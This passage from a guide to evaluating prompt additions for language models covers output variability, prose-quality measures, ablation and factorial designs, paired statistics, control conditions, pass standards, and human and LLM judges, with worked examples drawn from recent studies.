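3. Report the median and range of the headings, and the median and middle half of the word counts.
4. Report the share of outputs that parse, and the share of all pairs of runs that have the same section order. Twenty runs make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

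Suppose Dana's tasks go into a tracking program, so the teammate's request now ends "and finish with her tasks as a JSON list". The numbers in this table are invented.

| Runs | Headings | Order of sections | Words in each run | Task list parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | Decisions, discussion, tasks | 188, 195, 204, 210, 216, 221, 230, 238, 247 | 9 of 9 |
| 5 | 4 | Overview, discussion, decisions, tasks | 262, 275, 290, 301, 318 | 4 of 5 |
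| 4 | 0 | Discussion, decisions, tasks | 142, 150, 161, 173 | 4 of 4 |
| 2 | 6 | One section per topic, then tasks | 356, 402 | 1 of 2 |

The runs have a median of 3 headings, with a range of 0 to 6. The median length is about 226 words, and the middle half of the runs fall between about 192 and 283. Of the 190 possible pairs of runs, 53 (28%) have the same order. The task list parses in 18 of 20 runs (90%), but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) is wide, from about 70% to 97%. Even if the list had parsed in all 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be nearly 14%.

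After adding a guideline on layout, the teammate can repeat the test to see whether the spread has narrowed. Keeping the figures for each run is important. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered the same set of clinical questions three times, and its answers totalled 549, 557 and 559 sentences. Totals like these can look steady even if individual answers vary widely, because long and short ones cancel out.

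Word overlap is another way to compare runs. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two outputs share by the number that appear in either. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses this measure but warns that it counts harmless paraphrase as a difference. For a meeting summary, comparing section order is probably more useful.

### Generic and repetitive prose

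Faults in prose are harder to count because people disagree about what they are. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, linguistics and philosophy what makes text "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI writing. The researchers sorted the answers into three themes and seven types of fault.

| Theme | Fault | Automatic measure |
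|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Low density | Word predictability; ideas per word |
| Information utility | Irrelevance | None reliable |
| Information quality | Factual errors | None reliable |
| Information quality | Bias | Share of subjective words |
| Style quality | Repetitive or formulaic structure | Repeated words and sentence patterns |
| Style quality | Incoherence | None reliable |
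| Style quality | Unsuitable tone, including wordiness | Length and readability formulas, for some aspects |

Professional copy-editors then applied the scheme to news articles and short answers to search queries, some of them written by people. For each text, they said whether it was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages and labelled each with one or more of the seven types. Three editors did the main round, and all three marked the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could measure their agreement.

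The editors agreed fairly well on where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor highlighted overlapped with a passage the other had highlighted. But they agreed on whether a text was slop overall only about as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11.

How well annotators agreed on the types of fault depends on the statistic. Gwet's AC1, which gives higher values than kappa when a label is rare or very common, was 0.75 for factual errors, 0.73 for bias and 0.55 for density, but 0.24 for tone and 0.15 for structure. Kappa was below 0.2 for all seven types. Even so, texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to get the overall label, with a correlation of 0.63. Shaib and colleagues also found that factual errors and poor structure best predicted the label for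 short answers, while tone, coherence, density, relevance and bias best predicted it for news.

A team that wants to count weak prose should therefore have two people highlight specific faults, such as sentences that repeat an earlier point, rather than give an overall verdict. Software cannot yet replace them. With the editors' full guide in its prompt, GPT-5 called 8% of the texts slop, while the editors called 34% slop, and it found only 12% of the texts they had labelled slop.

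### Where the style comes from, and how it changes

Much of what people recognise as AI style comes from post-training. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base and post-trained versions of the same models continue the openings of human-written texts, including news, fiction and college essays. They kept only continuations within 20% of the human original's length. Pangram, the most accurate of the AI-text detectors they tried, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

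Detectors may have seen more text from chat assistants than from base models, which would exaggerate the gap. But Anand and colleagues also found a gap without using a detector, by looking for word sequences that also appear in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, the human originals overlapped with that collection most, text from the base models less and text from the post-trained models least. The researchers also computed the average difference between the internal activations of each post-trained model and its base version, and removed that component while the model wrote. The share of text that Pangram flagged fell by more than 73 percentage points for eight of eleven models. It fell by less than six points for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B, so the style is not always this easy to isolate.

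Post-training doesn't add every feature typical of model output, however. In Freeburg's tests, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 Markdown features in about 8,200 words, and the post-trained version produced 5 in about 9,200. The base version also used a few em dashes, and the post-trained version used none. Without any instruction on style, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words and GPT-5.4 used 1.43, while eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. A high em dash count is therefore weak evidence that a text is faulty or machine-written.

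The words people associate with AI go out of date quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, and gives its word counts per 10,000 words.

| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| underscore | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

Of 17 marker words from earlier research, 11 had more than doubled in frequency by 2024 compared with 2021 and 2022, but only 6 were still at double their earlier rate in 2026. "Intricate", "realm" and "showcase" faded along with "delve". Researchers may have used models to different degrees in these papers or deleted the notorious words themselves, so the figures are indirect evidence of what models write by default. They do show that a list of banned words from 2024 is partly out of date. Dashes between words rose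 from 1.21 to 2.08 per 1,000 words between 2025 and 2026, though Kosch and colleagues treat that single year's figure as provisional.

### A missed audience

Well-written text can still be wrong for its reader. A summary for Dana might mention "the issue Priya raised" without describing it, which makes sense only to people who were in the room. Readability formulas pick up little of this. Flesch reading ease, one of the measures in the CHI study, is

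206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means easier text. The formula can flag long words and sentences, but "the issue Priya raised" scores about 76, which counts as fairly easy.

A more direct way to count faults is to list questions that the reader should be able to answer. Before reading any output, the teammate might write down five: what the group decided, when the launch is, why it moved, what Dana has to do, and by when. Someone who missed the meeting then tries to answer them from the summary alone and underlines every term or reference that needs explaining. If that person can answer only three questions and underlines four phrases, the summary has left two questions unanswered and four phrases unexplained. The teammate could then add a guideline or a few facts about the reader to address those specific faults.

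## Designing the comparison

A fair test of whether guidelines correct a model's faults needs many tasks, with only the added text changing between conditions. If a team tries a new prompt on one meeting and prefers the summary to last week's, that proves little, because the meetings differ and the model's output varies even for the same request.

### The procedure

Suppose Dana's company wants to know whether a ten-page manual for meeting summaries is worth keeping. It could go about it like this:

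1. Write down the question, including the model, the baseline and the smallest gain that would matter. For example: "On the model we use now, does the manual raise the share of acceptable summaries by at least 5 percentage points over the minimal complete request?" Decide what counts as acceptable before anyone reads an output.
2. Draw tasks at random from the work the prompt is for, such as 160 transcripts from the past year. Picking memorable meetings would give odd cases too much weight.
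3. Use some of the tasks, say 60, to write and revise the prompts. Keep the other 100 as held-out tasks, which nobody looks at until the wording is final.
4. Write the conditions: the careless request, the minimal complete request, the full prompt, and any versions that contain only some of its parts.
5. Run every condition on the same held-out tasks, with the same model version and settings. Alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that a change at the provider affects them all equally.
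6. Repeat each run several times.
7. For each task, subtract the baseline's score from the prompted score, and analyse these differences.
8. Report the cost next to the gain: input and output tokens, running time, and the hours people spent on the prompt.

Huang (2026), in *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?*, followed most of these steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four skill files for work such as cleaning data and writing database queries. Nine model configurations, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, then attempted 56 tasks with and without the skills. Huang fixed the tasks and the correct answers before generating the skills, so nobody could fit one to the other. The average pass rate was 68.3% without a skill and 67.5% with a full one. The skills also made the input about 4.5 times as long, and the median output of the Claude models without extended reasoning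 rose from 432 to 783 tokens.

The difficulty of the tasks limited what Huang could detect. Without a skill, the pass rate was already above 80% on 28 tasks and below 30% on 11, which left 17 where guidance had a good chance of showing an effect. On those 17, the estimated effect of a full skill was −2.6 pp, with a 95% interval from −11.1 to 5.2. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, where they gave a coding agent a cheat sheet, document search and automatic checks for setting up simulations. On easier tasks, the bare agent was already close to the highest quality it could reach. On harder held-out tasks, the additions raised its score from 0.720 to 0.789 on a scale from 0 to 1.

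A random sample of real tasks shows what a company would gain in practice. If most of those tasks are easy, a separate set of hard tasks can show whether the guidance can help at all. The hard tasks should come from an earlier run, because some of the baseline's failures in the current run will be due to chance, and those tasks would improve on a second attempt even with no added text.

Held-out tasks guard against similar luck in choosing the wording. Suppose a team writes ten equally good drafts, and each draft's score has an independent random error of 3 pp. On average, the best-scoring draft will look about 4.6 pp better than it is. Scoring that draft again on held-out tasks removes this bias.

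### Three ways to test the parts of a prompt

A comparison of the full prompt with the baseline gives the value of the whole package. To decide which parts to keep, a team has to run an ablation, and the design of the ablation can change the answer. Take a prompt with two parts, guidelines and worked examples, and these invented success rates:

| Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Bare request | 50% |
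| Guidelines only | 60% |
| Examples only | 60% |
| Both | 62% |

If the team starts from the bare request and adds parts one by one, the guidelines raise the result by 10 pp when they come first and 2 pp when they come second. The same is true of the examples, so whichever part the team adds first accounts for most of the measured gain. If the team instead removes just one part from the full prompt, the result drops by only 2 pp, whichever part it is. Both parts then seem to contribute almost nothing, although removing both would lower the result by 12 pp. Llama 4 Maverick's results on the Slovak news task followed the same pattern.

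A full factorial design runs every combination, which here means all four prompts. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) traces the usual way of summarising such results to the statistician Frank Yates. The main effect of a part is the average of its effects with and without the other part:

main effect of guidelines = [(60 − 50) + (62 − 60)] / 2 = 6 pp

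The interaction measures how far the parts are from simply adding up:

interaction = 62 − 60 − 60 + 50 = −8 pp

The full prompt scored 62%, 8 points below the 70% it would have scored if the gains had added up. Some authors halve this difference, so figures from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula. A negative interaction between two helpful parts usually means that they overlap. Here the guidelines and the examples probably correct many of the same failures, so the team could keep whichever is cheaper and lose only 2 points.

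The three designs differ in cost and in the decisions they suit.

| Design | Prompts for 5 parts | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Adding parts one by one | 6 | Whether to take the next step in a planned order |
| Removing one part from the full prompt | 6 | Whether to delete one part and keep the rest |
| Full factorial | 32 | Which combination to use |

Removing one part at a time is therefore a sensible way to prune an existing prompt, as long as the team tests again after each deletion. In the example, the team could safely delete either the guidelines or the examples, but once one is gone, deleting the other would lose 10 pp instead of 2 pp.

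The factorial design uses its 32 prompts efficiently. Each part is present in 16 of them and absent from the other 16, so every output counts towards every main effect. But the number of prompts doubles with each new part, so ten parts would need 1,024. Researchers can reduce the number by treating related rules, such as everything about layout, as a single part, or by using a fractional factorial design, which runs only a balanced selection of the combinations. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) uses a fractional factorial design to test five changes to how models are built, with 16 of the 32 possible configurations.

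Running fewer combinations causes aliasing, which means that the team cannot separate certain effects. Suppose a team has guidelines, examples and a role, and runs only four of the eight possible prompts: each part alone, and all three together. To estimate the effect of the role, the team compares the two prompts that contain it (the role alone and the full prompt) with the two that don't (guidelines alone and examples alone). If guidelines and examples work unusually well together, that benefit appears only in the full prompt, so the team will attribute it to the role.

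With three or more parts, researchers sometimes report a Shapley value for each. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes it as the part's average marginal contribution across all the prompts that could include it. For the guidelines in the two-part example, it is 6 pp, the same as the main effect. This average doesn't show that the guidelines sometimes contributed 10 pp and sometimes 2 pp.

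### A full factorial on code: CodePromptEval

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, built a factorial data set called CodePromptEval. It contains 221 tasks from real Python projects, each asking for one function. The researchers removed anything from the task descriptions that already worked as a prompting technique, such as an example. They then tested five additions:

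- two sample inputs with the correct outputs
- a request to think step by step
- a persona, namely a developer who writes clean and maintainable code
- the function's signature, the line of code that gives its name and inputs
- a list of the packages available to the function

Each addition is either present or absent, which gives 32 prompts per task and 7,072 in total. GPT-4o, Llama3-70B and Mistral-Small (22B) answered every prompt three times, and a program ran the resulting functions against tests.

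The additions made less difference than Khojah and colleagues had expected. GPT-4o's pass rate was 47.5% with the bare request. Across all the prompts, it ranged from 47.1%, with only the request to think step by step added, to 57.5%, with the signature and the sample inputs and outputs. The signature significantly improved correctness in all three models, and the samples did so in GPT-4o and Llama3. The other three additions had no significant main effect on correctness in any model, and the prompt with all five additions did worse than the one with just the signature and samples.

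The signature and the samples overlap much as the guidelines and examples do in the invented case. On GPT-4o, adding the samples to the bare request raised its score by 4.2 pp. But when the prompt already contained the signature, adding both the samples and the request to think step by step gained only 0.1 pp. Khojah and colleagues explain that the signature and the samples both tell the model what goes into the function and what should come out. They also inspected 40 failures by hand and found that the samples helped mostly where the task description had left out edge cases or formats, which is a gain from specification in the sense used earlier.

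The best prompt also depended on what the researchers measured. Among GPT-4o's functions that passed the tests, 71% lacked a descriptive comment when the prompt included only the samples, compared with 22% when it combined the persona, the package list and the request to think step by step. Each prompt solved different tasks, so these percentages come from different sets of functions, but Khojah and colleagues consider the gap too large to be explained entirely by that difference.

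The score of 57.5% is probably slightly too high, because it is the highest of 32 scores on one set of tasks, with no held-out set to confirm it. Rudyk and colleagues reran a few of the conditions with GPT-4o in 2026, which gives a better idea of how well the results hold. On the 195 tasks that both studies scored, the gain from the samples was 3.9 percentage points in the original data and about 1 point in the rerun, and the score for the bare request fell from 47.7% to 42.3%. The rerun limited answers to 1,024 tokens, which may account for some of the drop.

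### How often the parts interact

Some experiments have found large interactions between parts of a prompt. In *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) combined three output formats (none, JSON or XML), three personas and three levels of urgency, the highest of which described a production outage and threatened job loss. They ran all 27 combinations on 164 Python problems with five OpenAI models. For each triple combination, they added the effects of its three parts to the baseline and compared the sum with the actual score. GPT-4o-mini scored 12.2 percentage points below the sum when the prompt combined JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The GPT-4.1 models were resistant to the effect, and structured formats improved the results of the reasoning model o3-mini.

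The 12.2 pp figure is the most extreme of 40 results, from eight triple combinations on each of five models, and is based on one answer per problem. The non-reasoning models were also limited to 512 output tokens. Instructions to be thorough may have pushed some answers past that limit, in which case the interaction is partly due to the limit rather than a conflict between instructions. Even so, Jadhav and colleagues found an interaction in the same direction across the GPT-4o family, so a team that tests a persona and a format separately cannot be sure of their combined effect.

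Interactions have been small in other studies. Huang crossed worked examples with reference notes and found an interaction of −0.8 percentage points. *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization* (2026) tested four features of a system that looks up documents before answering. Its three-way and four-way interactions were all at most about a fifth the size of the largest main effect, and an additive model described the results well.

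In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent instructions: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require several facts, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 0.233 with the tool-use instructions alone and 0.177 with all five, averaged over ten runs of 100 questions. A statistical model with only a separate effect for each instruction explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores, and it predicted left-out combinations better than one with interactions for every pair, so the gap is weaker evidence of interference between instructions than it first appears.

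The more striking interactions in this experiment deserve caution. In a single run, adding structured reasoning to the tool instructions lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, while adding it to tools, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. But these four instructions together averaged only 0.170 over ten runs, so much of the apparent reversal was probably noise. On grade-school maths, the paper's scores show that adding instructions one at a time would lead from tools alone (22% accuracy) to tools with reflection (33%) and then to the best combination (43%), contrary to Liu's claim that the process would stop at tools alone.

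A reasonable compromise is to run the bare request, each part alone, the full prompt, and the full prompt with each part removed. For five parts, this takes 12 prompts instead of the 32 needed to test every combination. If adding a part to the bare request improves the output about as much as removing it from the full prompt worsens it, the team can treat that part's effect as additive. If the two effects differ a lot, the team has reason to test more combinations involving that part.

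### Analysing the same tasks in pairs

Running both conditions on the same tasks makes the result more precise, provided the analysis keeps the pairs together. Suppose a company tests the bare request and the full prompt on 100 held-out tasks and gets these results:

| | Full prompt right | Full prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request right | 56 | 6 |
| Bare request wrong | 14 | 24 |

The bare request succeeds on 62 tasks and the full prompt on 70, a gain of 8 pp. To find the uncertainty, give each task a difference of 1 if only the full prompt was right, −1 if only the bare request was right, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 0.08. The variance is the share of tasks on which the conditions disagree, minus the square of the average:

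variance = 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936

standard error = √(0.1936 / 100) = 0.044, or 4.4 pp

The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about −0.6 to 16.6 pp. The data are therefore consistent with a large improvement or with none.

An unpaired analysis treats the two results as if they came from different tasks and adds their variances:

standard error = √[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 100] = 0.067, or 6.7 pp

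The interval then runs from about −5 to 21 percentage points. Most of the variation in scores comes from differences in task difficulty, and pairing cancels this because both conditions use the same tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement "free" because it needs no extra runs.

McNemar's test, used by Huang and by Jadhav and colleagues, uses only the tasks where the two conditions give different results. If the added text made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either condition. With 20 such tasks, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would then occur about 12% of the time in the exact version of the test.

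With 400 tasks and the same rates, the standard error halves to 2.2 pp and the interval narrows to about 3.7 to 12.3 pp, which excludes zero. Miller gives a formula for choosing the number of tasks in advance. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size δ, it comes to

n = 7.85 × variance / δ²

Detecting an 8 pp gain at the disagreement rate above requires about 240 tasks. Detecting a 4 pp gain requires about 970, because halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. A test of 20 or 30 tasks can therefore detect only very large effects. Huang's comparison of full skills with no skills had an interval from −3.8 to 2.0 pp, which rules out a large average benefit but not one of 1 or 2 pp.

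Reading the outputs for the six tasks that only the bare request got right can also reveal conflicts between the guideline and the task, which a team can fix by narrowing the guideline. In one of Huang's cases, the task was to fill in missing ages with the median, but the skill's reference notes recommended copying the previous value. The model followed the notes and failed. Huang also tried a general instruction to put the task before the skill. It fixed 12 of the 23 cases in which a full skill had turned a pass into a failure, but caused 8 new failures in cases that had passed with and without the skill.

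Running each task several times reduces only the error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, collecting two answers per task instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and collecting four cuts it by half. The reduction can never exceed two thirds, because the choice of tasks remains a source of error. With 400 runs per condition, it is usually better to run 400 tasks once each than 100 tasks four times each.

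Running each of 100 tasks three times still gives a sample of 100 tasks, not 300. The simplest approach is to average the runs for each task and analyse the 100 averages. Tasks that come in groups, such as five questions about each meeting, need the same care. Miller found that on one reading test with several questions for each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. The paper handles grouping by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.

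The test should use the temperature that people will use in practice. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the variation between tasks.

### Controls for other explanations

A reliable gain does not show which feature of the added text produced it. The full prompt is longer than the bare request, often leads to longer answers, usually took more work to write, and has its own wording. The comparison needs a separate control for each of these differences.

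| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text of equal length | Any long, structured prompt would have had the same effect |
| Equal token budget | The model did better only because it wrote more |
| Equal tuning effort for the baseline | The prompt's author had more chances to improve it |
| Several paraphrases of each prompt | One wording was lucky or unlucky |

For the length control, Huang wrote instructions for organising office supplies, with the same layout as the skills and within 1% of their length. The pass rate was 66.9% with these instructions, 67.5% with the real skills and 68.3% with no skill. None of these differences is statistically reliable, so there is no sign that the skills' advice on data science helped. Because the office-supply text did not reliably lower the pass rate, it is also less likely that the advice helped but the longer prompt offset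 the gain.

Irrelevant text can harm a model's output. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), models solved problems less accurately after reading a set of candidate solutions. Similarly long solutions to unrelated problems caused much of the same loss, so poor candidates could not fully explain it. But 104 of the 192 wrong answers in this control matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems, which suggests that the models often copied from those solutions. *PsyAgent* (2026) raises a related concern about its own control, which replaced one person's profile with another's of almost exactly the same length. The wrong profile may have misled the model, which would make the right one look more valuable than it is.

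The control must also match the question. Liu replaced the agent's instructions with meaningless padding and found that the real instructions scored six to nine times as high. Liu concluded that length does not explain why five instructions do worse than one. But the padded prompts scored about the same as the bare request, so they apparently lacked the tool instructions that the agent needed to submit an answer. A better test would have kept the tool instructions and padded them to the length of all five instructions.

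The token budget matters because a prompt that asks for a plan, a draft and a check makes the model write far more. A fair comparison gives the bare request the same number of output tokens, spent on a higher reasoning setting or several attempts. In Rudyk and colleagues' data, averaged over five prompting techniques, Qwen2.5 7B passed 36.4% of tasks on the first attempt and 42.4% within three. The gain was about 6 percentage points, while the two sample input-output pairs added only 0.9. Using the extra attempts requires a way to recognise the correct one, such as a set of tests. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a study of models repairing their own code, matches the output budget and includes a placebo that keeps the form of the error messages but removes or shuffles their content.

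Tuning effort is easy to overlook because papers seldom report it. Khojah and colleagues first wrote in their prompt that the function "uses" the listed packages, and models made errors with packages that the function didn't need. These errors became less common after the researchers changed the wording to "has access to (but does not necessarily use)". Such revisions are good practice, but they put an unrevised baseline at a disadvantage. The minimal complete request should therefore go through as many drafts, on the same development tasks, as the prompt it is compared with.

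### Paraphrases and formatting

Small changes to a prompt's form can affect results as much as changes to its content. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Llama-2-70B-chat, an older model. It also cites a study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrases changed the models' ranking.

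Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Most of the variation that Hua and colleagues saw in Gemma-2 9B disappeared when another model judged the written answers. On maths problems, an automatic scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as steady as the model judge. The researchers also had people check answers from Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4.1-mini to 50 questions from each of six tests, with 12 versions of the prompt. The verdict was the same for all 12 versions on 73% of the questions, but on only 52% in a test of graduate-level science.

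The average score can thus stay almost the same while many individual answers change between right and wrong. In the paired table above, some of the 14 tasks that the model got right only with the full prompt, and some of the 6 it got right only with the bare request, might have had different results after a trivial rewording. A change on a single task is therefore weak evidence about a guideline unless the output shows the guideline's effect, as it did with the missing ages.

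Three to five paraphrases of each condition are enough to reveal a serious sensitivity to wording. The paraphrases should keep the same requirements but vary the sentences, order and layout. Suppose those of the bare request score between 60% and 66%, and those of the full prompt between 64% and 70%. A team that compared one wording of each could find anything from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 10, depending on which two it chose. A team should report the average gain over all the paraphrases, along with the range.

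Testing paraphrases can also show which conclusions are too detailed for the data to support. In Liu's experiment, the tool instructions alone beat all five instructions together in each of three wordings, by 3%, 20% and 13%. The ranking of the six combinations was much less stable, with correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between wordings. Someone choosing a prompt could reasonably leave out some of the instructions, but would have little basis for preferring the second-ranked combination to the fourth.

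## Scoring the outputs

After running the same tasks with and without the added text, a team has to score the outputs. The right method depends on what a good output has to do, and each method misses some aspects of quality.

| Method | Tasks it suits | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Code, calculations, data extraction, fixed formats and lengths | Anything nobody wrote a check for |
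| Expert readers | Specialist content, professional writing | How well the text works for other people |
| Ordinary readers | Text for a general audience | Errors that take expertise to notice |
| LLM judges | Large numbers of open-ended outputs | Small differences in quality, especially when length or layout also differs |

Many tasks need more than one of these scoring methods. A program can count the words in Dana's summary and parse her task list, but a reader who missed the meeting has to judge whether the summary makes sense.

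### Automatic checks

A program is the obvious choice for scoring outputs when a rule can measure what matters, because it applies the same rule to every output and costs almost nothing to run. But a 118-word summary with a valid task list can pass checks of length and format and still give the wrong launch date.

How a program combines its checks also affects the apparent gain. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) tests agents with and without skills, and scores how fully they complete each task under a loose rule and a strict one. Skills raised loose scores by 5.1 to 7.4 percentage points and strict scores by 5.8 to 19.2. Under the strict rule, the models that did best without skills gained the most.

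Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern if an output passes only when every check succeeds. With ten independent checks, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 95% lifts the share of outputs that pass all ten from 35% to 60%. Raising it from 50% to 55% lifts that share only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

### The pass standard

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a team also has to decide how often the model must answer a question correctly to pass it. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt and applied three standards: all 100 answers right, at least 90, or at least 51.

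Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time. In 100 runs it will get about 80 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. It will pass the 51% standard practically every time. Its chance of getting at least 90 right is about 0.6%, and its chance of getting all 100 right is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion.

Suppose a guideline raises the success rate on that question from 80% to 95%. The average score rises by 15 percentage points, but the effect on whether the question passes depends on the standard. At the 51% standard, nothing changes because the question already passed. At the 90% standard, the chance of passing rises from 0.6% to about 99%. At the 100% standard, the question still nearly always fails, since the chance of getting all 100 answers right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

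The reference prompt in the Wharton tests ended with an instruction to write "The correct answer is" followed by the answer. The table shows how much higher the pass rate was with that instruction than without it.

| Standard | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 right | +8.6 pp | +12.1 pp |
| At least 90 right | +5.6 pp | +10.1 pp |
| At least 51 right | +1.5 pp | −1.5 pp |

The differences in the last row are within the range of chance, and GPT-4o's difference of 5.6 pp is borderline. The format line seems to have made the answers more consistent without changing which questions the models mostly got right. Perhaps the scoring program sometimes failed to find the answer when the line was missing. Missing a few answers in 100 runs would make a question fail the strictest standard but wouldn't change its result at the loosest.

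Another result makes the format line's role less certain. Two other prompts began with "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". Meincke and colleagues say these prompts changed only the opening, but at the two stricter standards both scored about as low as the prompt without the format line. Either the opening matters as much as the format line, or these prompts differed from the reference prompt in some other way.

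Opening the prompt with "Please" or "I order" made little difference overall. GPT-4o's pass rates were within 4 pp of each other at every standard. The only reliable difference was for GPT-4o-mini, which did 6.6 pp better with "Please" at the 51% standard. On single questions, however, "Please" raised GPT-4o's success rate by as much as 61 pp and lowered it by as much as 63 pp. The standard error is at most about 7 pp, so swings of that size are not due to chance. They cancelled out over 198 questions, but a team that tried both openings on only three or four could have concluded that either one was better.

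Meincke and colleagues also report that at the 100% standard, which requires a correct answer on all 100 attempts, neither model clearly beat the 25% expected from guessing. That comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because 25% is the guessing rate for a single attempt. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

The standard should depend on what happens to the output. If Dana's teammate reads each summary before sending it, the average success rate is a reasonable measure. If a program copies her tasks into a tracking system and nobody checks them, a standard of 90% or stricter is more appropriate.

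### Expert and ordinary readers

When quality depends on how a text reads, people are the natural scorers, but they can give opposite answers. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The models worked from instructions and examples in the prompt. Readers then compared a human passage with a model's, without knowing which was which.

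The 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13, where 1 means no preference and lower values favour the human writers. The 516 college-educated general readers preferred the models' passages, with an odds ratio of 1.82. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar split. By majority vote, experts chose the human text for quality in 82.7% of comparisons, 38.7 percentage points more often than lay readers did.

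The trained readers also agreed with one another more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08 for the general readers. The average over 516 general readers still showed a clear preference, but with agreement that low, asking three colleagues will give a nearly random result. Experts don't always agree either, as Shaib and colleagues' copy-editors showed.

*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) argues that such disagreements reflect real differences in what readers value. One group of readers, mostly lay people, values rich language and readability. A team should therefore recruit raters who resemble the intended audience. For a summary of a drug trial, doctors should also check the facts, because most other readers will miss a fluently written error.

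### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. It may choose the better of two outputs, give one output a mark, or answer yes or no for each criterion in a rubric. It can score thousands of outputs cheaply, but a team first has to check how well its judgments agree with people's.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with their built-in reasoning switched off. On MT-Bench comparisons that people had also judged, the better judges matched the human choice about 85% of the time but had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

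κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, can't account for all of it. With three equally common labels (A, B or tie), chance agreement (pₑ) is about 0.33, so 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their 85% leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) counted ties in both figures, and the best of its five judges had 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549. Judges therefore seem to do much worse when close pairs are included, which matters here because outputs with and without a guideline are often close.

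Judges differ more on questions with objectively correct answers. On JudgeBench, a set of such questions, Norman and colleagues found kappas of 0.875 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.606 for GPT-5.4 and 0.309 for GPT-4o.

Some model judges favour an output because it comes first or second. Norman and colleagues found that the first output's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's verdicts were also almost perfectly repeatable, so running a judge several times in the same order won't reveal the bias.

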